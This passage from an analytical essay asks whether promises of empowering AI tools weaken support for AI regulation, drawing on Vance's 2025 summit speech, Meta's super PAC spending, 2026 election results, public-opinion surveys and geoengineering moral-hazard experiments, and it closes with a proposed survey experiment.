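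Drago, Laine and Buterin all promise tools and ask for other measures too. The two company documents both oppose restrictions on releasing models, and neither proposes a general transfer of AI profits to the public. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as clearly meant to counter any wish in the US government to ban or limit open-weight models over safety concerns. That reading is consistent with a company using the promise of tools to argue against rules, although the letter's points about competition and security could be sound whatever its signatories hoped to prevent.

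The table doesn't support much more than this. Five documents are too few to show how advocates of tools usually behave, and a writer who makes no proposal about taxes isn't necessarily against them. Forethought, for example, wrote about which applications to build, a topic that doesn't usually call for discussing taxes. The table also has no data on readers, so it can't show whether the promise of tools crowds out their support for other measures.

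### A promise to workers and a warning about rules

The US vice president, JD Vance, made the clearest political use of the promise at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that the Trump administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path". He also said AI would make people more productive and would never replace human beings. CIO Dive also quotes him as refusing to see AI as a technology that will "inevitably automate away our labor force".

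If AI only ever makes workers more productive, a rule that holds it back costs them money without protecting them from anything, so someone who accepts that forecast has less reason to want the rule. But the argument depends entirely on the forecast, and the evidence on young workers' jobs gives some reason to doubt it.

Vance also gave reasons for opposing regulation that don't depend on workers. He said that restrictions would unfairly benefit established companies, and that America had attracted huge investment by keeping its rules open. He could have given the same warning without mentioning workers. So the speech shows a government using the promise to argue against regulation, but it doesn't show that the promise led the government to oppose regulation or persuaded anyone in the audience.

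### Meta's money

In September 2025 Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) reports that Meta was putting "tens of millions" into it to help fight state AI bills by electing state candidates from both parties. Tech companies were mainly concerned about state legislatures because Congress looked unlikely to pass much.

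Meta committed a total of $65 million to four super PACs, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, which relays a New York Times report. The committees were particularly active in states considering AI legislation or a halt to new data centres. In July and August 2026 they returned $25 million to Meta, leaving $40 million. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and didn't explain them.

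Such spending may have influenced legislative elections in California. Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to California's legislature* (2026) reports that Meta's California committee spent $2.6 million on five Democrats running for the state legislature, to elect people receptive to "AI innovation". Three of them won seats as new members. California Leads, which Meta and Google mostly fund, spent another $17 million. In one district, the labour leader Ada Briceño led her closest Democratic rival in her campaign's own polling. Meta, Google, Airbnb and others then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting her rival, and she lost. David McCuan, a political scientist at Sonoma State University, thinks the industry is trying to get ahead of the public's growing distrust of AI.

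This is good evidence that Meta wants fewer state rules and will spend money to get them, but weak evidence that a promise about empowering tools changed anyone's vote.

Voters often didn't hear the promise of better tools. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-funded groups in Texas were running advertisements that don't mention AI. If such an advertisement praises a candidate's record on another subject and he later votes against an AI liability bill, the money may have weakened regulation, but not by raising voters' hopes for a personal assistant.

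A high win rate is also weaker evidence of a committee's influence than it seems, because the committee can choose candidates who would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) examined the two largest AI political spending networks in the congressional elections. One was Leading the Future, funded by OpenAI's president and investors, and the other was Public First, which favours tighter rules and whose donors include Dario Amodei. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. They competed much harder in the primaries, where they spent $21.3 million for and against a single candidate in New York.

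Donors also don't fully control the legislators they help. Shaun Bowler, a political scientist at the University of California, Riverside, told Jefferson Public Radio that new members have to do things that help their districts, and that "One billionaire isn't the same as 100,000 votes." Meta may have supported a member because she already opposed AI rules.

### Whether the public relaxed

In July 2026 Meta began a national campaign with the slogan "The future is for everyone" to persuade Americans that AI would make their lives better. If the promise of tools makes the public less concerned, some drop in concern might have been visible by November.

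Most signs suggest that the promise of better tools is not weakening support for other measures. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Democrats winning contests across the country while criticising AI companies and data centres. One of them, Manny Rutinel of Colorado, had made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign. Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says that the new Congress is wary of AI and that people in the industry, including some at the companies, wonder whether their outreach in Washington did more harm than good. McCuan thinks technology money backfired in one California district because it made a candidate who wanted moratoriums on AI better known.

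But an election is a poor measure of this. People voted on many other matters, and a national swing helped Democrats everywhere. Concern about AI might have been even higher without Meta's campaign. People can also dislike data centres and billionaires without having a firm view on liability law. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the promise of tools had made the American public complacent by the end of 2026. They are weaker evidence about legislators, who hear the companies' arguments more often than voters do.

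### Surveys and experiments on AI

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks at support for rules more directly. It surveyed people in seven countries and asked how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among people who knew more about AI. Trust in technology companies made no significant difference. The study also included a conjoint experiment, in which people rated imaginary regulations whose features varied at random. Even the less popular options scored above 4, the middle of the scale.

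Perceived risk and support for rules are linked, so a promise of better tools might weaken that support by making AI seem less risky. But the survey compared people who already held different views of the risk and didn't change anyone's view, so the link may exist because cautious people both worry about AI and like regulation in general. The result for trust is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that someone can trust the companies and still want the law to bind them.

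Optimists may not oppose rules either. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) statistically maps survey answers about AI and European Union rules. In that map, the belief that AI will make life easier was the strongest influence on seeing AI as an opportunity. Among people who saw it that way, support for regulation depended on what they thought of the policies. Someone who expects AI to make life easier could therefore still think current rules don't go far enough. These findings are also correlations, so they can't show what would happen if a company made more people optimistic.

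Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi come closer. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they tested the complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased software. Across three experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms.

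This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern, so that more for one subject means less for another. It doesn't settle the question about tools, because two warnings can easily reinforce each other, whereas a promise gives people a reason to relax. Also, Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and a person can stay concerned about AI while deciding that a new tool will deal with the risks better than a new law.

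### The comparison with climate engineering

Climate researchers have studied a closer parallel for years. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, and solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight. Critics fear that people who hear about either will see less need to cut emissions. Economists call this moral hazard, as when a driver takes more risks once he has insurance.

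Some experiments have found that the promise of a tool can weaken support for other measures. In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) gave 984 American adults different information about carbon removal. People who read about it in general terms, or about machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, saw climate change as less of a threat, and this lowered their support for policies to cut emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about planting forests didn't have this effect, and it directly raised support among conservatives.

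An indirect effect of this kind doesn't always lower overall support, because a direct effect can offset it. Suppose reading about carbon removal makes people less afraid, which lowers their support for a carbon tax by 0.2 points, but also convinces them that the problem has a solution worth paying for, which raises their support by 0.2 points. Their overall support would be unchanged, even though the reduction in fear had a negative effect on it. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that direct positive effects partly offset the loss in some cases.

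How writers present a technology also affects support for other measures. *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi et al., 2019) found that Americans who read about geoengineering as a major solution worried less about climate change and gave less support to cutting emissions. Presenting it as a partial solution had a smaller effect. Surprisingly, presenting it as disastrous also lowered support for cutting emissions.

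Other researchers found the opposite of moral hazard. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz told some of more than 650 participants about putting particles in the atmosphere, then let everyone pay for emission cuts if they wished. Those who had heard about the particles did more to cut emissions than those who hadn't. The data suggested that they found the technology threatening and wanted to make it unnecessary. This is better evidence about behaviour than answers to a question about attitudes, although paying for a small emission cut is much easier than accepting a large tax.

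The comparison with geoengineering applies best to how writers present a technology. Zuckerberg describes giving everyone superintelligence as "the best and most realistic path" to a good future, which is close to calling it a major solution. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe tools as one part of a portfolio. If people respond to AI as they did to geoengineering, Zuckerberg's framing should weaken support for other measures more than Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's does. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

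The reassuring result from the climate experiments carries over poorly to AI. Merk and colleagues' participants apparently did more because the technology frightened them. A free tutor or a helpful personal agent frightens far fewer people, so it may not provoke the same reaction. People also use AI tools themselves, which they don't do with solar geoengineering. Someone who relies on an agent every day may come to oppose any rule that could take it away, even if she still worries about AI in general. None of these experiments could detect such attachment, because it would grow over months of use.

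Another difference is that carbon removal and emission cuts reduce the same quantity, so more of one can justify somewhat less of the other, while a negotiation tool and a liability law do different jobs. If a treaty-inspection tool makes a slowdown easier to enforce, hearing about it should make a reasonable person more interested in slowing down. But some tools are closer to substitutes. A good retraining tutor may make income support a little less necessary, and a voter who then wants slightly less of it isn't necessarily mistaken.

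Policymakers may respond differently from the public. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) tested this with a game in which groups had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to ordinary mitigation. The others kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But the policymakers expected them to stop and so withheld geoengineering, although everyone would have done better with it.

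People who distrust the promise of tools could make the same mistake. A foundation might refuse to fund treaty-inspection software because it fears that voters will then lose interest in regulation. If that fear is wrong, the foundation has given up software that might have made regulation easier. The game had a small group and clear rules, so it is only a warning about what can happen. In a real legislature, a company can also pay to spread the idea that tools make rules unnecessary, which no player in the game could do.

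It would be fairly cheap to test directly whether the promise of AI tools weakens support for other measures. Researchers could give one group an article that presents AI tools as a reason not to regulate, a second group an article that presents them as a complement to regulation, and a third group an article about another subject. Then they could ask everyone whether they support a specific liability law, a specific tax and a limit on training. If 60% of people normally supported the law, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 55%. With 300 in each, they could reliably detect only a fall of about 11 points or more, and might wrongly report that the promise had no effect. They would also have to repeat the test with people who had used an AI agent for several months.
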